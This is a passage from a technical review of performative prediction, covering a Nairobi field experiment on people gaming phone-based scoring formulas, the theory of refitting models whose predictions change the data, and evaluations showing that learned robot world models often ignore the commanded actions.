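When drift is performative, retraining the classifier also changes the drift. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) simulated loan applicants who alter their features in response to a classifier. When the classifier stayed fixed, the features kept moving in one direction, and a neural network trained on the first shift could partly undo later shifts. After ten rounds, this correction raised the original classifier's accuracy from 63.2% to 67.5%. When they retrained the classifier every round, the direction varied, and the correction became smaller and much less reliable.

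A classifier retrained on fresh outcomes was more accurate than either, at 71 to 72%, so retraining is still the better choice for a bank that learns the outcomes quickly. But each retrained model is a new policy that starts on a new date. To separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the date, the bank can first use each new model in a random half of its branches, provided that applicants don't move between branches.

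## A scoring rule that people in Kenya learned to game

Makowski and colleagues had to decide how their simulated loan applicants would react to a classifier. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025; an earlier version, from 2020, is titled *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight measured how real people react. They ran a field experiment in Nairobi with an app that paid people according to how they used their phones.

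The app imitated digital lenders, which score applicants on their calls, texts and other phone habits. At the time, 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan. Some people game these scores. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that one man used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for months, then took $30,000 in a day.

Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they made weekly payments instead. The 1,557 participants installed the app, which recorded more than 1,000 measures of phone use. In the first 19 weeks, participants got a flat payment in some weeks and a payment for one randomly chosen behaviour in others, such as 12 shillings (12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the last eight weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings if it "guessed" that the participant had some characteristic, such as a high income. About a third of these offers named only the characteristic,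 while the rest also showed the formula, with a calculator for trying out different numbers of calls and texts.

### The cost of changing a habit

The researchers assume that changing a behaviour from its natural weekly level $x_0$ to $x$ costs a person $\tfrac c2(x-x_0)^2$ in effort and inconvenience. If a formula pays $\beta$ cents per action, the person does best at

$$x=x_0+\frac{\beta}{c}$$

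The random payments of the first 19 weeks give an estimate of $c$ for each behaviour. It is 0.035 for sending texts, so a payment of 1 cent per text adds about 29 texts a week. It is 0.48 for making calls, so the same payment per call adds only about two calls a week. Incoming calls are even harder to change, because someone else has to make them.

A change that was the same for everyone would do no harm. If all participants sent 11 fewer texts, the formula's constant term could make up for it. But people differ. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability find it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th, so a score that was supposed to measure income partly measures skill at gaming. The *strategy-robust* formula allows for this by minimising the expected error after people have reacted:

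$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\ \mathbb E\big[(y-\alpha-\beta(x_0+\beta/c))^2\big]$$

Here $y$ is the right payment for the person, and $c$ varies between people. An ordinary regression leaves out the term $\beta/c$. For the high-income offer, the two methods gave these formulas (the predicted changes are for a typical participant):

| Behaviour | Ordinary, cents per action | Predicted weekly change | Robust, cents per action | Predicted weekly change |
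|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | −0.395 | −11.3 | −0.107 | −3.1 |
| Texts received | 0.065 | +1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evening texts | 0 | 0 | −0.121 | −2.1 |
| Calls made | 0.625 | +1.3 | 0.542 | +1.1 |

The robust formula still uses texts, but gives them less weight.

### When the formula is public

Participants who knew only the characteristic mostly guessed wrong about how to appear to have it. Across all the offers, their behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 38.5% of the estimates. When participants saw the formula, this share rose to 75.4%, although only 16.7% of the estimates were both in the right direction and statistically significant.

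The next table gives each formula's typical error in dollars. This is the root mean squared difference between what the app paid and what it should have paid, given the person's real characteristics.

| | Ordinary | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted, if nobody reacts | 3.66 | 3.74 |
| Observed, formula hidden | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Predicted, formula public | 7.78 | 4.02 |
| Observed, formula public | 4.64 | 4.13 |

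An engineer who compared the formulas on old data would choose the ordinary one, which does slightly better in the first row. Publishing that formula raised its error by 23%. The robust formula, when published, had an error only 9.3% above the ordinary formula's error when hidden. The 51-cent gap between the two published formulas is statistically significant ($p=0.021$), but for the high-income offer alone the gap is 19 cents and could easily be chance ($p=0.495$).

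This average probably overstates the benefit for a typical scoring rule, since Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026, online appendix) chose characteristics partly because the two methods gave different formulas for them. Even the best-fitting formula also had little advantage over a flat payment to everyone, which nobody can game. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income, so the flat payment's error would have been only about 1.5% larger than that formula's.

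### Refitting until nothing changes

Most companies keep the formula secret and refit it when it stops working, rather than modelling how people will react to it. Björkegren and colleagues show how badly this can fail in a simulation with three behaviours, using settings they chose so that gaming would do a lot of damage. The first formula had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 in use. Refitting it to the new behaviour gave errors of 1.9 in training and 1,491 in use. A thousand rounds later, the formula was still alternating between two versions, with errors in use of 8,401 and 1,101, though each version fit its own training data well. The robust formula had an error of about 7 both in training and in use.

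Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such loops. It starts from the *distribution map* $\mathcal D(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of the data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Let $\ell(z;\theta)$ be the model's loss on a data point $z$. A model $\theta_S$ is *performatively stable* if refitting it to its own data returns the same model, and $\theta_O$ is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that it brings about:

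$$\theta_S=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

$$\theta_O=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

In the first line, the data stay fixed while the search tries different models. In the second, the data change with the model.

Suppose a model consists of one number, its prediction $\theta$, and the outcome then averages $1+0.5\,\theta$. An operator who starts by predicting 0 sees outcomes that average 1 and refits to 1. The outcomes then average 1.5, and the next refits give 1.5 and 1.75. The predictions settle at 2, where the outcome also averages 2. (With squared error and constant noise, 2 is also the optimum.)

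At this point the model passes every test on its own data. But an operator who concludes that the outcome is 2 whatever the prediction has a self-confirming model. Predicting 3 would raise the average outcome to 2.5, and predicting 0 would return it to 1. Any straight line that gives an outcome of 2 at a prediction of 2 fits the current log, including a flat line, on which predictions have no effect. The operator could find the slope from the earlier rounds, if they kept those records and nothing else changed in the meantime.

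### When refitting converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that refitting converges to a single stable model if

$$\rho=\frac{L\,\beta}{\gamma}<1$$

$L$ limits how far the data move for each unit of change in the model, $\beta$ limits how much the slope of the loss changes when the data move, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The example uses squared error, for which $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are equal, so $\rho$ is the 0.5 in front of $\theta$, and each refit halves the distance to 2. Refitting would alternate between 0 and 1 if the outcome averaged $1-\theta$, and the predictions would grow without limit, starting with 1, 2.5 and 4.75, if it averaged $1+1.5\,\theta$.

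The condition fails whenever people act on a cutoff, as clinicians do if they treat every patient above a certain risk. Suppose a traffic app forecasts the journey time on a small road. If the forecast is under 25 minutes, drivers crowd onto the road and the journey takes 30. If it is 25 or more, the journey takes 20, so no forecast can be right.

Farina and Perdomo (2026) get around this in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* by letting the operator pick a model at random from a list each time. Such a *mixture* is stable if no single model would have a lower loss on the pooled data. The app could forecast 24.9 minutes on half of all days and 25 on the others. The journey would then average 25 minutes, and no single forecast would fit the pooled records noticeably better. Stability of this kind ends the cycle of refitting, but whichever forecast the app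 gave would still be off by about five minutes.

For convex losses, a stable mixture always exists, however people react. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, produces a stable mixture. The number of deployments it needs grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall from exact stability. Farina and Perdomo's new method needs roughly $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ deployments for a model with $d$ parameters, and they proved that this is close to the minimum when $\varepsilon$ is small. Finding a single stable model, rather than a mixture, is in general at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium when $\rho$ is well above 1.

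### Stable, optimal and accurate

A stable model can be a poor choice. Suppose a bus company that runs $\theta$ buses a day has costs of $\theta^2/2$, and each bus earns $0.8\,\theta$ because a better service attracts more passengers. With 10 buses, each earns 8 and the profit is 30. An analyst who treats the 8 as fixed calculates that 8 buses would be best, with a profit of 32. But after the cut, each bus earns only 6.4 and the profit is 19.2. If the analyst refits the model, the best number appears to be 6.4 buses, and with further refits the service shrinks towards zero, which is the only stable choice and the least profitable. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that refitting can converge to the worst model even when $\rho$ is below 1.

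An optimal model need not be accurate. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a lender has two equally large groups of applicants. If the lender predicted a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, 60% of the first group and 40% of the second would repay. Applicants with a higher predicted chance of repayment get a lower interest rate, so each extra percentage point of predicted repayment raises the actual repayment rate by 0.3 points.

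The stable predictions are 64.3% and 35.7%, and both come true. The optimal predictions are 75% and 25%, although only 67.5% and 32.5% then repay. To see why these wrong predictions have a lower squared error, split the error for a prediction $q$ and a true rate $r$ into two parts, as Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) do in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*:

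$$\text{expected error}=(q-r)^2+r(1-r)$$

The second part is the uncertainty of the outcome itself, which is smallest when nearly everyone repays or nearly everyone defaults. The stable predictions have a total error of $0+0.230=0.230$, and the optimal ones have $0.006+0.219=0.225$. The lender lowers its total error by making people more predictable, which in the second group means causing more defaults.

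Tsoy and colleagues find the same push towards extremes in their model whenever outcomes move in the same direction as predictions. When outcomes move against predictions, as on the small road, a provider who ignores the reaction may distort outcomes more than one who optimises for it.

### Learning the effect of a prediction from records

Operators would like to learn how people react without deploying a series of models. In 2022, Celestine Mendler-Dünner, Frances Ding and Yixin Wang worked out when the records from one deployment are enough. They consider only predictions that affect outcomes without changing the model's inputs, which excludes the phone users in Nairobi. They also require a record of the prediction made for each person.

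Suppose a person's outcome averages $x+0.5p$, where $x$ is a recorded feature and $p$ is the prediction, and the deployed model always predicts $p=2x$. This is stable, since the outcome then averages $2x$, which matches the prediction. But the records would fit equally well if the outcome averaged $2x$ regardless of the prediction, or if it averaged $p$ regardless of the feature. Records of more people don't help distinguish these explanations, because two people with the same $x$ always get the same $p$. The tank regulator had the same problem, since its correction was always the same multiple of the temperature.

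Such records have one advantage over a hospital's, because a computer calculates $p$ from recorded inputs alone. Hidden information therefore can't influence the prediction the way it can influence a doctor's choice of treatment. But the records lack variation in $p$ that $x$ doesn't explain. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors identify three possible sources of it.

Randomness is the most reliable source of variation in the predictions. If the system adds random noise $e$ to each prediction, perhaps to protect privacy, the outcome averages $2x+0.5e$, and a regression on $e$ recovers the 0.5. The checkerboard detector's swaps also vary predictions on purpose, but they cause many more errors.

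Rounding can also help. If the lender reports only "good" or "poor", an applicant just above the cutoff and one just below it have nearly the same $x$ but different predictions. If repayment would otherwise change smoothly with $x$, a jump in repayment at the cutoff is the effect of the prediction. To apply this result to applicants far from the cutoff, the analyst must assume that the prediction affects them in the same way.

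The third source is a model more complicated than the world. Suppose the deployed model predicts $p=2x+0.1x^2$ and the outcome averages $2x+0.05x^2$. If the analyst knows that the direct effect of $x$ is a straight line, all the curvature in the outcome must come from the prediction, so the prediction's effect is $0.05/0.1=0.5$. This inference fails if the direct effect might also be curved, and the analyst can't tell from the records whether it is.

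### Slow reactions and changing transitions

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map has no memory, so deploying the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. Real populations often take time to react. Suppose the average outcome still moves towards $1+0.5\,\theta$, but covers only a fifth of the remaining distance each month. If the prediction changes from 0 to 1, the average rises from 1 to 1.1 after one month and to about 1.37 after six, on its way to 1.5. An operator who measures the effect after one month will estimate it as 0.1 instead of 0.5.

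The Kenyan figures have a similar limit, because each offer lasted only about six days. The researchers also deliberately excluded one kind of learning: participants who had seen the formula for a characteristic never later got a hidden formula for the same one. Their finding that secrecy protects a formula for a week doesn't show that it would for a year, since the man with the 30 SIM cards needed several months.

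When the population has memory, today's prediction also affects what the provider has to predict later. Tsoy and colleagues treat this as a form of reinforcement learning, in which the prediction is the action and the population's current behaviour is a state that the provider can't fully observe. In their two-period version, the provider updates predictions faster than people adapt. The provider then does better by giving a slightly wrong prediction in the first period, because this makes outcomes in the second more predictable.

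In *performative reinforcement learning*, the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy, so $p(s'\mid s,a)$ becomes $p_\pi(s'\mid s,a)$. Debmalya Mandal, Stelios Triantafyllou and Goran Radanovic introduced the framework in a 2023 paper. They proved that, under certain conditions, repeated re-optimisation converges to a performatively stable policy, meaning a policy that is best for the environment its own deployment produces. One of these conditions is *regularisation*, an added penalty that stops the best policy from changing abruptly when the environment changes slightly.

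The penalty matters because an ordinary optimiser always takes the better option, however small its advantage. Suppose a navigation app divides drivers between two roads, each of which takes 20 minutes when empty and 30 when everyone uses it. If the app sends everyone down the first road, the second looks ten minutes faster, so the app sends everyone there next, and then the first looks faster. A penalty on lopsided divisions could limit the app to moving three percentage points of drivers away from an even split, towards the faster road, for each minute of difference. The share on the first road would then go from 100% to 20%, 68% and 39%, and eventually settle at 50%. With a weaker penalty that allowed six points per minute, the shares would swing wider until the app was again sending everyone down one road at a time.

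### Modelling the reaction or testing each policy

The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies problems by how much the operator knows about the distribution map. An operator who can simulate the reaction to a model can try thousands of models without deploying any, while one who knows nothing about the map has to deploy a model to see its data.

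The argument for modelling how applicants react is strongest when a company wants an optimal model. To check that a model is stable, the company only has to refit it to the data produced under it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that showing that a model is optimal requires comparing it with every other model, each on the data that it would bring about. No company can deploy every model to collect that data. Modelling the reaction also lets a company prepare for gaming before the first applicant tries it.

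But if the model of how people react is wrong, a robust formula could do much worse than an ordinary one, as Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge. The model's inputs are also hard to get without an experiment. When they asked 171 people to guess how far Kenyans would change each behaviour for money, the costs of changing behaviour implied by the guesses correlated only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, formulas based on the guesses still did substantially better than ordinary ones for one characteristic, and about the same for another.

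Testing each policy afresh avoids assumptions about how people react, but it is slow. Farina and Perdomo give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy only a few dozen new models a year. For a model with 10 parameters and $\varepsilon=0.01$, their formula gives about 46 deployments, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, which could take more than a year. How people react may change in that time, and their guarantee assumes that it doesn't. The result would also be a stable mixture, which may be far from the best choice.

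The two approaches work better together. Björkegren and colleagues used simple payments to model the reaction, chose formulas with the model, and then tested those formulas on real participants. The model predicted that the robust formula, when public, would have an error 9.8% higher than the ordinary formula when hidden, close to the observed 9.3%. It also predicted that making the ordinary formula public would raise its error by 112%, but the actual increase was 23%. The model was good enough to pick the better formula, but a company that used it to decide whether the ordinary one was safe to publish would have overestimated the damage almost fivefold.

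## Learned world models for robots that may ignore the action

Robot engineers also want to know what an action would do before a robot takes it, and many now train neural networks to predict this. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form, in which the model takes the current observation and a planned series of actions and predicts the states that follow. Some models generate the future camera images. Others compress each image into a *latent state*, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, and predict the next list. Engineers train both kinds on recorded robot runs until the predictions match what happened next.

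Most of these recordings show a person or a trained policy completing a task. *MiraBench* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) points out that robot datasets contain few failures and that the people who compile them often filter failures out.

### How a model can predict well without the action

Suppose an expert steers a gripper towards a cup, moving it 10 millimetres per step, give or take 1. A model that ignores the command and always predicts 10 millimetres towards the cup is typically off by 1 millimetre. But if the gripper moves 10 millimetres away from the cup, the prediction is off by 20 millimetres.

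Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove the extreme case. Let $f(x,a)$ be any model's prediction of success in situation $x$ after action $a$, and suppose the expert always takes the action $\pi(x)$. Then the model

$$h(x)=f(x,\pi(x))$$

doesn't use the action at all, yet it fits every recording exactly as well as $f$ does. (The tank regulator's log had the same gap.) The proof shows only that the data permit such a model. A real network may still learn about actions from related situations or from small variations in what the expert does.

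Training favours using the action if the data contain enough pairs of recordings that start from the same situation and end differently. Suppose one action led to success and another to failure. A model that ignores the action has to give both the same probability of success. Its average loss is lowest when that probability is 50%, which gives a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, per recording. A model that gives the successful action 95% and the failing one 5% has a loss of only 0.05 nats per recording.

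Models with latent states have a further weakness, because training also determines what the latent state contains. Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *AVL-JEPA* that the usual objective favours whatever is easy to predict, such as unchanging scenery, over the harder effects of actions. Engineers add penalties to stop the network from giving every image the same latent state. These penalties measure how latent states vary across images, so they don't penalise a model for making nearly identical predictions for two different actions.

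### Predicted success for actions that fail

Xu and colleagues tested Cosmos Policy, a released model that chooses a robot's actions and predicts future images. It also predicts a *value*, which is meant to be higher when success is more likely. They took successful demonstrations from LIBERO-Goal, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and altered the actions partway through, for instance by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early. They then ran the altered actions in the simulator to see the actual outcomes.

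The task failed in 484 cases, and the model gave 79% of these runs a value above 0.5. Its average value was 0.601 for failing actions and 0.603 for successful ones, so its values hardly distinguished the two. Yet the robot completed 98.4% of the tasks when the same model controlled it.

A lack of failures in the training data can't be the whole explanation. The official data already included 300 failed runs among 2,000 records, and further training with extra copies of the failed runs left the share at 78%.

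More training on successes can make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues compared 12 model configurations, including DreamDojo, a video model for robots. Further training on recordings of a humanoid robot raised the smaller DreamDojo's task-completion score from 14 to 92, but its score for showing failure when an action should fail dropped from 48.7 to 23.1. A version seven times larger scored 12.8 on failures both before and after this training.

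However, Yang and colleagues inferred from basic physics that their altered actions would fail. When Xu and colleagues executed actions altered in the same six ways, only 484 of 1,680 runs failed. Some of the predicted successes that *MiraBench* counts as errors may therefore be correct, although the robots and tasks were different and many of the alterations were mild.

In *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoided this uncertainty by replaying every action sequence in a simulator and comparing the gripper's real path with its path in the generated video. They tested six models trained on expert runs. The average error, which includes a penalty for visibly broken videos, was 0.022 to 0.048 metres higher for other actions than for the expert's. Some videos looked normal but showed a movement that did not match the commanded actions.

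### Nudging an action and measuring the response

Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026), in *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, slightly changed the actions given to TD-MPC2, a world model that predicts latent states, and compared the predicted responses with the real ones. Let $\Delta_i$ be the true change in the positions of the robot and the object after nudge $i$, and $\hat\Delta_i$ the predicted change. Their action-perturbation score (AP) is equivalent to

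$$\text{AP}=\frac{\sum_i\lVert\hat\Delta_i-\Delta_i\rVert}{\sum_i\lVert\Delta_i\rVert}$$

A perfect model scores 0, and a model that ignores the nudge scores 1. Each $\hat\Delta_i$ is the difference between two predictions from the same starting point, so any constant error in the predicted positions cancels out, and the score can differ from ordinary accuracy.

The researchers froze the released TD-MPC2 components except the *dynamics head*, the part that predicts the next latent state. They retrained this head separately on three kinds of data, with 100,000 interactions each: expert runs, expert runs with random noise added to every action, and a uniform sweep of the workspace. They then applied 34,400 nudges per task along 50 new runs. The table gives the results five steps after a nudge, for pushing a cube to a goal and inserting a peg into a box:

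| Training data | Push: position error | Push: AP | Peg: position error | Peg: AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert with noise | 0.033 | 0.62 | 0.120 | 0.75 |
| Expert only | 0.039 | 0.72 | 0.154 | 1.39 |
| Uniform sweep | 0.135 | 2.28 | 0.218 | 1.53 |

Both measures rank the heads in the same order, but position error understates the difference on the peg task. The expert-only head has 28% higher position error than the head trained with noise, but its AP is 85% higher and is worse than the score it would get by ignoring the nudge. One step ahead, the two heads have the same position error on this task (0.025), but their AP scores are 0.89 and 0.65.

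Scores above 1 mostly occur because the predicted response to an action is too large, typically by a factor of two to five. Expert data don't determine the effect of actions the expert didn't take, so a network trained on them may overestimate that effect as easily as ignore it.

Training with noise didn't always help. On the push task, the expert-only head had the better AP at one, two and ten steps. At ten steps it also had the larger position error, so which head was better there depends on the measure. The test favors the head trained with noise, because a nudged expert run closely resembles that head's training data. The uniform sweep probably did badly because 100,000 interactions were too few to cover the whole workspace.

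Part of each score comes from having to read positions off the latent state, so even perfect latent predictions would score 0.37 on the push task and 0.19 on the peg task. The test also requires returning to exactly the same starting state for every nudge, so for now it works only in simulation.

Francisco, Deng and colleagues (*Recovered or Memorized?*, 2026) found a similar gap when they nudged TD-MPC2's latent state instead of its actions. In six of seven training settings, the model tracked a simulated pendulum ten steps ahead significantly better than simple baselines, such as looking up the most similar recorded state. But its average response to the nudges was further from the true response than no response would have been.

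### A navigation model that received the wrong actions

A model can also seem to follow actions badly because the evaluation software gives it the wrong ones. *Was the Model Given the Right Action?* (Apon, Hasan and Rahman, 2026) reports this fault in the released code for Navigation World Models (NWM), which predicts what a moving robot's camera will see. NWM works in chunks and receives the robot's forward movement, sideways movement and turn for each one. The training code and the evaluation code used different calculations to get these numbers from the same recorded path.

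Suppose a robot turns left 90 degrees in one chunk and drives straight ahead in the next. The training code measures each chunk relative to the robot's heading at the start of that chunk, so it records the second movement as forwards. The evaluation code measured every chunk relative to the heading at the start of the whole run, so it recorded that movement as sideways.

The training code also multiplies each forward movement by 0.267 and subtracts 1/3. The evaluation code subtracted the 1/3 only in the first chunk, which made every later movement look longer by 1.25 units (a unit is the usual spacing between points on the path). When the robot's total turn passed 180 degrees, the evaluation code recorded a jump of about a full turn.

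Apon and colleagues gave the same frozen model the actions that the training code would have produced. Over 150 outdoor clips, the average image error in the 16 seconds after the start fell by 42%.

They also tested whether the model follows its actions, because better images don't prove that it does. For each of 50 clips, they generated one 16-second future from the clip's own actions and four from the actions of other clips, then checked which final image was closest to the real one. The clip's own actions gave the closest image for 15 clips before the repair and 40 after it, compared with 10 expected by chance. On average, the images from other clips' actions were further from the real one than the image from the clip's own actions, by 0.061 before the repair and 0.162 after it.

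The researchers also trained a network to estimate the robot's motion from pairs of images. They regressed the estimated turn in the generated video on the commanded turn. A slope of 1 would mean that the video turns as far as commanded. The slope was 0.741 before the repair and 0.965 after it. They treat this result as exploratory because the estimator passed their preset check for turning but failed the one for forward motion.

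Ordinary prediction scores did not reveal the fault because a high error looks like a weakness of the model, and errors normally grow as predictions reach further ahead. The two calculations agree in the first chunk, so a short test gives the same result with either. The scores also looked normal, because NWM's own evaluation script, run with the faulty actions, gave errors within 5% of the published ones at 8 and 16 seconds. The published evaluation may have had the same fault, but this close match does not prove it.

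Because the whole calculation has to match, correcting only the missing subtraction raised the error. An engineer who found only that mistake could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

A model that ignores its actions can hide errors in how those actions were calculated. Apon and colleagues measured how much the predicted images changed when they substituted another clip's actions, then divided this by the change from a new random seed. The ratio was 2.25 on the outdoor clips but only 0.90 on Go Stanford, an indoor dataset that NWM wasn't trained on. On Go Stanford, the faulty actions described paths that ended an average of 3.8 metres from the real endpoint, yet correcting them lowered the error by only 1%. For DrivingWorld, a driving model with a ratio of about 1, doubling the commanded distance made the predictions more accurate.

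### Prediction error, task success and rankings

*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three abilities: predicting a plausible future, predicting how actions change it, and measurably improving a robot's decisions. Different evaluations measure these abilities, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

*Open-loop* evaluation gives the model recorded actions and compares its predictions with the recording, as in the NWM study. Repairing the actions in that study moved one of five NWM versions from first place to fourth. It also put NWM slightly ahead of another model, EgoWM, which had been slightly ahead before the repair.

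In *closed-loop* evaluation, the robot acts on the model's predictions and the evaluator counts successes. Qiao and colleagues changed how they trained a latent world model, which raised its success rate on a simulated pushing task with noisy camera images from 15.3% to 81.5%.

An improvement on one kind of test may not carry over to another. Apon and colleagues found that their repair did not measurably improve decisions, although they tested only 20 cases. In a simulated kitchen, Xu and colleagues retrained Cosmos Policy and nearly quadrupled the difference between the values it gave to original and altered actions. The robot then opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28 before the retraining.

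As with the tank regulator, task success tests only the actions that the planner chose, so it is weak evidence about the model's other predictions. Suppose a policy proposes several action sequences, each with a 98% chance of success, and the planner executes the one with the highest predicted value. The robot would succeed 98% of the time even if the predicted values were random. Errors in the model's predictions about failing actions would show up only if the policy proposed such actions.

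Engineers would also like to compare policies inside a world model instead of on real robots, which requires the model to rank the policies as real tests would. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, but their LIBERO-Goal results suggest how the ranking could go wrong. The released model gave a value above 0.5 to 79.1% of failing runs and 69.5% of successful altered runs. Suppose these rates held for every policy and an engineer counted each value above 0.5 as a success. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time would score 70%, and one that succeeds 50% of the time would score 74%, so the engineer would pick the worse policy.

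### Adding failures and unusual actions to the data

To address this, Xu and colleagues trained the model on altered demonstrations and their real outcomes, adding 242 failures and 580 successes to the original data. The share of failing runs with a value above 0.5 fell to 30% in their main model and to between 38% and 43% in three repeats, compared with 80% after the same amount of training on the original data alone. In the policy example, the main model's rates would give scores of 59% and 46%, which would rank the policies correctly but show a gap of 13 points instead of the real 40. The retrained model also wrongly predicted failure for more of the successful runs, 38% instead of 31%.

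Failures from the policy's own attempts helped much less. In a comparison with 140 failures of each kind, the average difference between the values of successful and failing actions was 0.124 with altered demonstrations and 0.014 with the policy's own failures. An altered demonstration uses the same actions as a successful one up to the alteration, so the two resemble the matched pairs in the proof. But the two sets of failures also differed in type and timing, so Xu and colleagues don't claim that this resemblance is the only reason altered demonstrations helped more.

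A model can also avoid predicting false successes by always predicting failure. On another set of tasks, LIBERO-10, the released model gave only 2.5% of failing runs a value above 0.5, but gave 99.7% of successful runs a value of 0.5 or less. The retraining, which used altered demonstrations only from LIBERO-Goal, changed almost nothing on LIBERO-10.

The remedy also worked on a real robot arm that moves a cup. Xu and colleagues trained a video model on 90 executed failures, along with successful runs. Three outside raters then judged whether its predictions for 15 failing action sequences from new demonstrations showed a success. By majority vote, none did, compared with 8 before this training. The improvement did not clearly carry over to picking up a cube.

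Chen and colleagues instead widened the range of actions by adding altered expert actions, actions from learned policies and random feasible movements. This lowered the average error from 0.071 to 0.037 metres for the model Motus and from 0.031 to 0.024 metres for DreamDojo.

Qiao and colleagues mainly changed the training objective. Their network must also infer the robot's action from the change in latent state, so the latent state has to retain the effects of actions. In a simulated navigation task, the correlation between predicted and physical differences among candidate actions rose from 0.35 to 0.53. This method can preserve information about actions that is in the data, but it can't supply the effects of actions missing from the data.

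A robot can drop a cup 90 times to improve its model, but crashing a car that often would be too dangerous. Engineers can run dangerous actions in a simulator instead, though the trained model may inherit the simulator's errors. Adding a little noise to an expert's actions, like the small test signals in the power grid, is safer but rarely produces a serious failure. Training a model on one kind of failure also doesn't reliably prepare it for another. When Xu and colleagues left tilted-wrist failures out of the training data, the share of these failures with a value above 0.5 fell from 83% to 75% in one test group but rose from 58% to 70% in the other.
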